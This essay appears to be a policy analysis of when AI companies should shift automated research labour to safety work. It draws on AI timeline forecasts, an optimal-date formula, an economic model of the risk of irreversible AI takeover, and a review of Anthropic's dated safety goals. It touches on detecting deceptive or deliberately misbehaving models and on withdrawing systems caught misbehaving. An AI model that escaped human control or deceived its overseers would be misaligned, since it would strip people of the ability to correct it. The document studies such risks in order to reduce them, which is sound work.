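Published forecasts are about different milestones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" the company's AI systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. An outcome with a 10 percent chance could also be called plausible, so this isn't a median forecast. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI systems do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

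The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities for a range of dates, which are more useful for choosing one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August for Automated Coder, the AI that would fully automate software engineering:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
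| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

One of their simpler models shows why the range is so wide. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

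months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. His overall forecast, which draws on more evidence, is six months earlier. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, Automated Coder arrives in November 2027. If the uplift now is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, it arrives in spring 2030.

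In November the group published much shorter forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

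### How quickly the forecasts change

In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for this takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it. The group's forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025, then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that in the three months since the group's previous forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, a change of about 18 months each.

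New data explained part of this change. METR had revised its tests, and the latest models continued a fast trend. But Kokotajlo had also reconsidered what Automated Coder requires. He had thought an AI would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take three years of human work. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that to one year. Better measurements of current models wouldn't have settled how long the tasks needed to be.

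The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that real progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. By November, the group put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, but a company that set its dates in February would have had good reason to think it had more time.

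The November forecasts may change again. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold acceleration possible. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who greatly revised their views because of METR's report had probably been mistaken before, since the companies were already describing rapid progress.

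Waiting for more data might not help much. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when Automated Coder will arrive. The answer was that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow, especially if progress looked slower than expected. The probability would then be spread over more years, because compute and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly later on.

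### What a year's error means for capability

If the chosen date turns out to be a year late, AI systems could become much more capable before the safety share rises. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated 4.5 months. At a four-month doubling time, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year delay. During an 18-month delay, the size of the revision in early 2026, it would grow about 23-fold.

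At the seven-month doubling time that IFP cites, AI systems could do tasks 3.3 times as long after a year's delay. The faster figures partly reflect a recent change in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, and this acceleration may not last. A system that can do tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Converting delay into task length mainly shows that a timing error that would be minor in most company plans could matter a great deal here.

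### A formula for the best date

Let E be the harm from each month that the company is too early in raising its safety share, mostly lost capability research, and let L be the harm from each month that it is too late, which is extra danger. Let F(d) be the probability that the danger has arrived by date d.

Now consider moving the date back by a month. If the danger hasn't arrived, which has probability 1 − F(d), the company saves E. If it has arrived, the company loses L. Moving the date back is worthwhile as long as E × (1 − F(d)) is greater than L × F(d). The best date is where the two are equal:

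F(d) = E / (E + L)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to order before knowing how many will sell. If late and early months are equally bad, the company should choose the median date. If a late month is twice as bad as an early one, it should choose the date by which the danger has a one-in-three chance of having arrived. If a late month is nine times as bad, it should choose the date by which that chance is one in ten.

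Nobody has measured E or L, and people will disagree about them. Someone who mainly worries about delaying new medicines will choose a larger E than someone who mainly worries about losing control of AI. But if people agree that being late is much worse than being early, they may not have to agree about timelines. In the August forecasts for Automated Coder, the medians are 26 months apart, but the 10 percent points are only five months apart. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland could agree on a date in the first half of 2027 even though they disagree about whether Automated Coder will probably arrive in 2027 or 2030.

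The three forecasters are colleagues who share a model, so other people's 10 percent points will vary more than theirs. Someone who puts the 10 percent point in 2035 would still object to a date in 2027. If the danger begins before Automated Coder, even January 2027 could be too late. The November forecasts strengthen the case for an early date, because they put a system more capable than Automated Coder in 2027.

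### A worked example

In this example, the danger follows an exponential distribution: it has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, and arrives after 36 months on average. Each month early counts as a loss of 1, and each month late as a loss of 9. These figures are illustrative, though the distribution is fairly close to Halstead's August forecast up to the median. He gave Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving within 5 months and a 50 percent chance within 29, while the distribution here reaches those chances at 3.8 and 25 months.

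The probability that the danger has arrived by month d is 1 − e^(−d/36). Setting this to 10 percent gives d = −36 × ln(0.9), or 3.79 months. The expected cost of a date d is:

C(d) = 36e^(−d/36) + 9 × (d − 36 + 36e^(−d/36))

The first term is the cost of being early, and the second is the cost of being late.

| Date for raising the share | Cost of being early | Cost of being late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
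| Now | 36.0 | 0 | 36.0 |
| 3.8 months (best date) | 32.4 | 1.7 | 34.1 |
| 25 months (median arrival) | 18.0 | 62.6 | 80.6 |
| 36 months (average arrival) | 13.2 | 119.2 | 132.4 |

Raising the safety share on the average arrival date leads to nearly four times as much loss as raising it on the best date. Raising it immediately leads to only 5 percent more loss than waiting for the best date. So if a company isn't sure exactly when the best date is, it should probably raise the share now.

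The best date depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the company still expected the danger after 36 months on average, but was certain that it would arrive between months 30 and 42, with every moment equally likely. The best date would then be month 31.2, and the expected loss would fall from 34.1 to 5.4. With a range of 0 to 72 months, the best date would be month 7.2 and the expected loss 32.4. When lateness does a lot of harm, greater uncertainty makes the best date earlier because it raises the chance that the danger will arrive soon.

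An event trigger does not require a forecast, but it has a detection lag. If the trigger always fires, each month of lag adds 9 to the loss, so a three-month lag gives a loss of 27, compared with 34.1 for the best date. The trigger is better than the best date only if the lag is shorter than 3.79 months.

The comparison also depends on how soon the danger is likely to come. If the average arrival time were 12 months instead of 36, the best date would result in a loss of 11.4, and raising the share immediately would result in a loss of 12. The trigger's loss would still be 27, because its lag would not change. If the average arrival time is below about 28 months, the best date does better than even a trigger that never fails and is only three months late. People who believe the November forecasts therefore have a reason to prefer a fixed date, while those who expect the danger to take many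 years have a reason to prefer a trigger.

### How long is a realistic lag?

METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some idea of whether three months is realistic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November, Infobae reports. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models between August and October, according to The Indian Express, so the systems were changing while METR investigated them.

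Even then, Anthropic had not said whether it had crossed its own threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would report where it stood "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat. If Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, the lag was already 3.7 months when METR published. That is about the lag at which a trigger stops being better than the best fixed date in the example. A company that tested every month and let an outside evaluator declare the result could probably act faster. But METR's investigation was a research project with unusually good access, and a company could easily take longer when a large part of its capability research was at stake.

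### Adding a trigger to a backstop date

A company could raise its safety share three months after the danger arrives or after 24 months, whichever comes first. If the trigger works, there are three possible outcomes:

- The danger arrives in the first 21 months, and the share rises three months late. This has a 44 percent chance and contributes 11.9 to the expected cost.
- The danger arrives between months 21 and 24, and the backstop raises the share less than three months late. This contributes 0.6.
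- The danger arrives after month 24, and the share rises early. This contributes 18.5.

The total is 31.0, which is 4.0 more than with the trigger alone. The company in effect accepts the extra 4.0 in exchange for protection in case the trigger fails.

If the trigger never fires, the share rises at 24 months whatever happens, at an expected cost of 76.8. Let q be the probability of this failure. The expected cost of the combined rule is then:

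31.0 + 45.8q

This is lower than the best date's 34.1 only if q is below about 7 percent, so the company would have to be about 93 percent sure that its trigger would fire. That is a lot of confidence to place in a new kind of measurement, particularly if the company judges the result itself. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating it fully. An evaluator who overlooked the same possibility might wait for full automation while the danger was already growing.

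A high failure rate isn't a reason to do without the trigger, though. Adding a trigger to any date can only help if there are no false alarms, because it changes the outcome only when the danger has already arrived and the date has not. The weakness of this rule is the 24-month backstop, which leaves the company exposed for too long if the trigger fails. The best backstop depends on q:

| Chance that the trigger never fires | Cost with a 24-month backstop | Best backstop | Cost with the best backstop |
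|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 33.3 | 16 months | 33.0 |
| 10 percent | 35.6 | 10 months | 33.5 |
| 20 percent | 40.2 | 7 months | 33.8 |

Each of the three best backstops does slightly better than the date alone. A company that doubts its trigger should keep the trigger and move the backstop to an earlier date.

### Testing the assumptions

The example treats every late month as equally harmful. If AI systems keep getting more capable, the fifth month late is probably worse than the first. Suppose the loss from lateness starts at 9 a month and doubles every four months, in line with the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A year's delay then produces a loss of 364 instead of 108. The best date moves only slightly, from 3.8 to 2.9 months away, and its loss rises from 34.1 to 34.4. But the trigger that is always three months late now has a loss of 35.4, which makes it worse than the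 best date. The 24-month backstop is also worse than the best date for every value of q, because its loss is 34.9 with a perfect trigger and about 449 if the trigger fails.

In the example, a trigger with a three-month lag that never missed the danger could give a false alarm first in almost four-fifths of cases and still do no worse than the best date. Until the danger arrives, it is always 36 months away on average, so a false alarm makes the company act 36 months early on average, a loss of 36. A correct alarm leads to a loss of 27, because the company acts three months late and each late month counts nine times as much as an early one. If that weighting is right, the company should choose a sensitive trigger and tolerate some mistakes. In practice a false alarm could do further harm, since managers who had given up research for nothing might ignore the next warning.

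The example also has a single increase, whereas a schedule can have several. The first few points of extra safety labour probably do more good than the last few, so delaying the early steps may do more harm. A company could raise its share from 12 to 18, 24 and finally 30 percent. If being a month late did nine times as much harm as being a month early for the first step, three times as much for the second and the same amount for the third, the best dates would be 3.8, 10.4 and 25 months away. This gives the company a reason to take the first step almost immediately even if it is unsure about the last. The calculation assumes that each step's benefit doesn't depend on when the company takes the others, or on whether early safety work keeps its value.

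Finally, the company in the example can't revise its date, although forecasters revise their estimates constantly. Being able to choose an earlier date would have been useful in November 2026. Allowing a later date is more dangerous, even if the company follows the formula honestly. Suppose 3.8 months pass and the company believes that the danger hasn't arrived. The average wait for the danger is still 36 months, so the formula gives a new date another 3.8 months away. The company could keep postponing the increase for as long as it believed the danger hadn't arrived.

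Postponement makes sense if the company has a reliable test. If it checked for the danger every 3.8 months and never missed it, the share would rise less than two months late on average, with a loss of about 17, half that of a fixed date. But if each check had a one-in-three chance of missing the danger, the advantage over a fixed date would disappear. That calculation assumes a second check has a fresh chance of catching what the first one missed. If the company repeats the same flawed test, it may well miss the danger every time.

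## Whether early safety work is worth as much as late

If a company raises its safety share too early, the best-date formula counts each early month as a loss. The loss is smaller if the early work still protects people when more dangerous systems arrive. If that protection offsets half the loss, the best date in the worked example moves from 3.8 months away to just under two. If it offsets the whole loss, the company should raise the share today. But doing the work early gains almost nothing if stronger AI systems will soon redo it in an afternoon.

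Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how the value of safety work depends on its timing, and his results mostly favour early work. He developed the model in two working papers in autumn 2026. One covers where extra safety compute should come from, and the other, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), covers whether a regulator can limit both risk and delay. Gan took many of his numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project, which thinks extra time is worth most late in the takeoff period.

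### Safety knowledge as a stock

In the model, an AI company at what Gan calls full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, so safety has about 9 percent of research compute. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the takeoff period ends 18 months after Automated Coder.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

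dS/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s / 0.05)]

Here s is safety's share of all compute. Half of the growth in knowledge at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from studying the models it has released. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Tripling the share from 5 to 15 percent therefore makes knowledge grow only 37 percent faster.

The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens now if it hasn't happened yet, is

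λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. h is the danger of using a system of that capability, and it builds up for as long as the system runs. k is the danger of building a more capable system, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Knowledge reduces both dangers. At the 5 percent share, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, including the hazard from much stronger systems.

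The danger comes very late. Capability reaches the middle of its range after about 15 months, and three-quarters of the full-speed danger comes in the next three months. The hazard in the last month is high enough that, if it stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. Almost any safety work in the first year therefore comes before most of the danger, and in the basic model none of it goes out of date.

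### What front-loading gains

Gan compares several ways of giving safety more compute by taking it from customers. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, so stronger systems arrive on the same dates as before.

| Safety's share of all compute | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 58% |
| 25.8 percent for about the first 12 months, then 5 percent | 52% |
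| Twelve steps, starting above one-third and falling to 5 percent by about month 15 | 51% |

Under each of the last three rules, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. At 25.8 percent of all compute, safety has about a third of research compute, close to the 30 percent at the end of the example schedule. But under Gan's best rules the safety share starts high and falls, while the example schedule raises it from a low start. His result supports a large increase at the start of takeoff better than small quarterly steps during it.

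Early work is better only partly because the knowledge protects people for longer. If the company gave safety the same 25.8 percent in the last 12 months instead of the first 12, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's formulas would be about 56 percent, just four points higher. However, customers would lose about 22 percent of their services, nearly twice as much as with early work. By then the company has several times as much compute and much better models, so each percentage point taken from customers deprives them of more.

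A company that would take the labour from capability research, as a rising safety share of research normally does, has less reason to act early than one that would take the compute from customers, but it still has some. When Gan allows a larger sacrifice by customers and lets his rules cut capability research too, the best rules make the deepest cut at the start. An early cut delays every later system and gives safety knowledge more time to build up while the systems already running are still fairly harmless.

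Gan explains that in earlier economic models by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), a society should shift resources towards safety as it grows richer, if extra consumption quickly loses its value. He attributes his opposite result to three modelling choices: lost services count the same at every date, danger ends with the takeoff period, and learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount.

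The last choice is hard to accept for automated research labour, because it means that 5 percent of a huge fleet of agents learns no faster than 5 percent of a small one. In the example schedule, safety labour grows twelvefold in a year, but only the tripling of its share would count. If the part of safety research that uses compute grows with the square root of compute, compute growth no longer favours early work, though other parts of the model still do.

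### Where the numbers come from

As an example, the AI Futures Project supposed an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, which a good system of outside risk assessment could cut to about 40 percent. It stressed that it was highly uncertain about these numbers. The 75 percent is a judgement, as are most of the model's inputs.

Gan then treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and sets the productivity of safety research to the value that makes the pause work that well. The figure of 8.3 percent a month comes from this step, not from a measurement. The model's results therefore depend on the assumption that safety research is this productive, and are not evidence for it.

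These judgements change the results a good deal. If the pause would have cut the risk to 30 percent, Gan's best customer-funded rule leaves a 43 percent chance of catastrophe. If the pause would have cut it only to 50 percent, the rule leaves 58 percent. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the same kind of rule leaves about 14 percent. Front-loading is better in all of these cases, so that conclusion is safer than any particular estimate of the risk.

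Gan's finding that early commitment sacrifices little calls for similar caution. He tests it on 13 versions of safety research, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after takeoff. When safety work doesn't advance capability, its productivity doesn't affect what customers lose or when stronger systems arrive. The company can therefore choose from the same safety shares in every version, and roughly the same share is best in each.

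That share may still achieve very little. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in Gan's baseline and the systems are just as dangerous, a constant 14.5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. The company wouldn't regret its choice, because no other feasible constant share would have done much better.

Safety work that also speeds up capability research is the exception, because better systems then reach customers sooner and make up for some of the services those customers lost. A company that committed to its safety spending without knowing this in advance would spend too little, since the same budget would have allowed more.

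### If the research achieves nothing

A constant share fixes when stronger AI systems arrive and lets the risk vary with how well safety research works. Under a limit on monthly risk, the arrival date varies instead. In Gan's scenario, a limit that requires a 12-month delay at baseline productivity requires 25 months if safety research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Like a constant share, a calendar schedule lets people plan ahead but leaves the resulting level of safety uncertain.

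Gan tests a version of the compute floors that gives safety 25 percent of compute and capability research 7.7 percent. This version stretches the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. He also tests a floor that takes compute only from customers and causes no delay. For each level of productivity, he adjusts the dangers to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with compute floors | Risk with a customer-funded safety floor |
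|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 46% |
| Half | 40% | 60% |
| A quarter | 60% | 68% |
| Zero | 80% | 75% |

In the last row, the compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The company builds the same series of systems but keeps each one in use for longer, and it learns nothing from the extra time that would make them safer. The customer-funded floor doesn't raise the risk because it doesn't slow the company down, but customers lose services with no gain in safety.

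The risk of backfiring is much smaller for a schedule like the example. By January 2028, that schedule leaves capability research with 22 percent less compute. If the same cut applied throughout takeoff, the delay under Gan's formula would be about a month and a half, compared with a year for the floors. If the safety research proved worthless, the schedule would mostly waste labour, and it would add far less exposure to dangerous systems than the floors would.

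### Extra time while AI is weak

The AI Futures Project objects that constant shares gain time mostly while AI systems are weak, and the arrival dates in Gan's model fit that objection. The compute floors add 12 months to the takeoff period, and about 11 of them come before capability reaches the middle of its range. The second half of the range, where three-quarters of the full-speed danger lies, takes a little under four months instead of about three.

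Yet the same floors cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 16 percent at Gan's baseline productivity. They can do so because knowledge gained in the 11 early months protects people just as well in the last four. If most of that knowledge went out of date, the AI Futures Project's objection would be very strong.

The project mentions a case in which early time is more useful than late. If rivals can easily steal a company's models or copy them by training on their answers, a company that stays longer at low capability gives its rivals less to take. The project also warns that regulating companies by their near-term risk may not encourage long-run alignment research. A required safety share could support that research, provided the company doesn't use all of it for immediate fixes.

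Part of the disagreement arises because Gan's front-loading result is about when to do safety research, with the dates of stronger systems held fixed, while the AI Futures Project's objection is about when to slow capability research. A company could sensibly move agents to safety research early and slow its most dangerous training runs later. If a schedule delays capability research by only a month or two, the timing of the safety research matters more than the timing of the slowdown.

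They do disagree about the value of a pause. Gan estimates how much cumulative hazard a month's pause saves:

v = m × A − w

The net benefit of a month's pause is mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained during the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the present system in use for that month. At the start of takeoff, with safety at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls below zero just before month 16, after which a pause does more harm than good.

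Most of that fall comes from w. Three-quarters of the danger still lies ahead at month 15, so the knowledge is still useful, but by then the company is running a dangerous system while it learns. The AI Futures Project proposes that a company withdraw a system it has caught misbehaving. That would lower w and make a late pause much more attractive than in Gan's calculation. Gan also finds that late delay is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if danger continues after the takeoff period.

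### Knowledge that fades

Researchers may learn little about future models by working on today's. For example, a method for detecting deception in one kind of model may fail when companies change how they build models. Gan accounts for this by assuming that knowledge loses value as capability advances. In a separate change, he assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, since better AI systems should also be better safety researchers.

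He then asks when a company should pause development for 12 months and move its capability compute to safety. After the pause, the company resumes development at the original pace, a year late.

| Safety research at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
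| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when knowledge fades and research also improves, and even then it gains about three points. The best time to start the pause in that case is month 9 of an 18-month takeoff, when capability has covered less than a fifth of its range and the dangerous final months are still well ahead. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the best start in the same case moves to month 26, and waiting gains about six points.

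Fading reduces the value of early work more than these small gains from waiting suggest. It lowers the benefit of an immediate pause from 60 points to about 44, and a company can recover little of that loss by waiting. It also weakens Gan's most extreme plan for early work, in which a company puts all of its compute into safety for a year before resuming development.

This plan relies on compute quadrupling during the year. The company can then repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50, and put the rest into safety. If all the knowledge survives, the company can keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month even when safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the baseline. If half is lost, safety research must be 107 percent as productive. Customers get nothing for 30 months in either case, so no company is likely to try this voluntarily.

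A threefold improvement may also be too small. Gan assumes that, for the same compute, AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of takeoff, while in his baseline safety research doesn't improve at all. Defending that baseline requires a substantial assumption that favours early work, such as that better researchers face harder problems, so each month of safety research still removes the same fraction of the danger. Gan calculates that front-loading relative to customers can reverse only if safety productivity rises more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period. It would easily rise by more than that if AI helped safety research nearly as much as capability research.

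Early work may also lose far more than half of its value, as the essay by a member of Apollo Research predicts. Suppose early work produces enough knowledge to halve the danger. If half of that knowledge survives, it cuts the danger at the end of takeoff by 29 percent. If only a tenth survives, the cut is 7 percent. Someone who expects the second outcome should value early work mainly for the protection it gives during the early months and any head start it gives the safety teams.

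### Which early work keeps its value

Before companies had AI agents to allocate, people who worked on existential risk asked the same question about human researchers. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that the answer depends on the kind of work. Work on a specific danger is worth less long before the danger arrives, because researchers don't yet know what form it will take. But work that sets the direction of a field, improves the researchers' own abilities or brings in more people is worth more early, because later work benefits from it. Some problems also need a long series of steps that must be taken in order, however many people are available later.

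A company could apply Ord's distinction to its agents' work. In 2027 the agents might build tests, monitoring tools and ways of checking research, and wait to study a particular model's faults until that model exists. Carlsmith hopes that early automated experiments will produce methods for checking conceptual work, which would make later research better. So an early safety share of 20 percent could be worth a lot or very little, depending on what the agents work on.

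Ord's point about long series of steps may apply less to agents, because they can take each step faster than people. But it still applies fully to work that has to wait for a long training run or for people to check the results.

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a more general case for early work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He argued that we don't know when a danger will arrive, that extra work has diminishing returns, and that more people will probably be working on the problem later. If AI comes soon, only the early work will have happened. He concluded that people may invest too little in preparing for early AI even if they think it unlikely.

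Diminishing returns are especially important because automated labour is growing. In the example schedule, safety labour rises from 10 units in January 2027 to 120 a year later. If results grow with the square root of labour, 5 extra units add about three times as much in January 2027 as in January 2028. But raising the safety share by 5 percentage points adds 5 units in January 2027 and 20 in January 2028, and the 20 units improve results slightly more than the 5 do. Diminishing returns therefore favour adding a given amount of labour early, but don't clearly favour raising the safety share early.

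In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled how quickly philanthropists should spend their money. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35 percent, depending on when they expect advanced AI. Their model applies only partly to AI companies, because a funder who waits can invest the money and spend more later, while a company can't store this month's agent-hours. If the company doesn't use them for safety, it will probably use them for capability research, which brings the danger closer.

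All of this assumes that agents can do useful safety work early. The Anthropic project that IFP describes suggests that they can do some, but its two human researchers are too few to show how agents compare with people in general. The value of early work depends on whether its methods will work on stronger models, which a good score on today's models doesn't show.

### A date before Automated Coder

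Both papers measure time from Automated Coder, and in Gan's richer rules the shares change when capability reaches set milestones. His results therefore describe an event trigger that occurs at exactly the right moment. They don't test a share that rises on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2028, whatever has happened by then. A fixed date could fall before or after Automated Coder, and the two errors have different effects.

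Suppose the company gives safety 25.8 percent of its compute from the first day of takeoff until capability reaches the milestone at about month 12. The chance of catastrophe is then 52 percent. If the increase starts three months late and ends at the same milestone, Gan's formulas give about 58 percent. If it starts three months late but lasts a full 12 months, they give about 53 percent. The company can therefore make up for most of a short delay by extending the increase, provided it still has enough time before the final months, though customers lose more because the extra months come later.

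If the date comes a year before Automated Coder, the company starts takeoff with extra safety knowledge. Gan's model doesn't cover that year, so any estimate is an extrapolation. If the agents are half as productive at safety research that year as they will be at Automated Coder, and the company keeps the higher share through that year and the first 12 months of takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 52 to about 41 percent. If half of the early knowledge also goes out of date before takeoff, the chance falls only to about 46 percent.

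By this estimate, the extra year gains 6 to 11 percentage points, but customers lose about a quarter of their services for that year if the compute comes from them. A company that shares Gan's view of the danger would probably accept that. A company that thinks the full-speed risk is 5 percent would gain less than one point and have much better reason to wait until it knew whether its agents' safety research was any good.

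## Whether AI companies have kept dated safety promises

A company that sets an early date for a larger safety share still has to move its agents to safety research when the date comes. No company appears to have tried this, so the evidence comes from similar promises. OpenAI once pledged a fifth of its compute to safety research. Anthropic has published dated safety goals, and it also promised to pause under certain conditions but later withdrew that promise.

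### Anthropic's dated goals

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it promised to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic hoped the roadmap would be a "forcing function" for work that requires several departments to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices, and that can conflict with commercial priorities. Moving agents from capability research to safety would be this kind of work.

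The table shows the status of each goal at the end of November 2026. The original dates and wording of the closed goals come from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive the company keeps alongside the roadmap.

| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic announced two projects on 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no dated goal followed |
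| First phase of a project on extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", according to Anthropic in October |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared the goal met on 8 July |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, according to Anthropic in October |
| Alignment checks on Claude | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October |
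| Internal red-teaming that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |
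| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due |

Anthropic has closed seven of the twelve goals. It says it finished four on time or early, allowing a day for the announcement of the first. It declared the policy proposals complete a week late, postponed one goal and retired another. This is a fairly good record for eight months, but it relies entirely on Anthropic's own assessment.

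The clearest success is in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In February it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined, with only "moderate confidence" that it could. It then compared an automated system with the bounty's results on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic had described the test before it knew the result, so it couldn't easily have adjusted the goal to fit.

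The security project is harder to grade because outsiders can see how far the deadline moved but have to rely on Anthropic's account of how much it finished. Anthropic wanted to know how its research would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The first phase was an inventory of what this would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to concentrate on its broader security improvements. In October it reported that it had made the inventory and also built prototype environments, which the first phase didn't require. But it hadn't focused on the physical controls, and the public update contains no estimate of costs or timelines.

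The roadmap that Anthropic published in May gave the date as 15 September in its main text but 30 September in its log of changes. The company corrected the error on 29 July.

The alignment goal was the closest to safety research. Anthropic had promised to keep its public "constitution" for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, in line with the one it uses in training. It had also promised to check its training data against the constitution, and to test its methods for detecting misbehaviour on models deliberately trained to misbehave. In July it relaxed the first promise. Anthropic originally had 90 days from an internal change to update the public text, but now the 90 days would start only when it deployed a model trained on the new version.

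On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had done much of the work, but had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may have been sensible, but the roadmap currently has no target date for alignment work. Anthropic has promised only to keep the public constitution up to date and to publish more about its thinking.

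Anthropic doesn't believe that a date always helps. After finishing its report on customer data, which it sometimes needs to detect misuse, it had six weeks to set a further goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, because it was already starting a major project on the subject and thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. If those processes fail, outsiders will have no missed deadline to cite.

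Anthropic's goal for 15 January 2027 is to publish either a proposal for how policymakers could target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. This is easy to check, but almost impossible to fail because either document would count. If Anthropic decides against a proposal, it would at least have to give its reasons.

### Goals without a safety share

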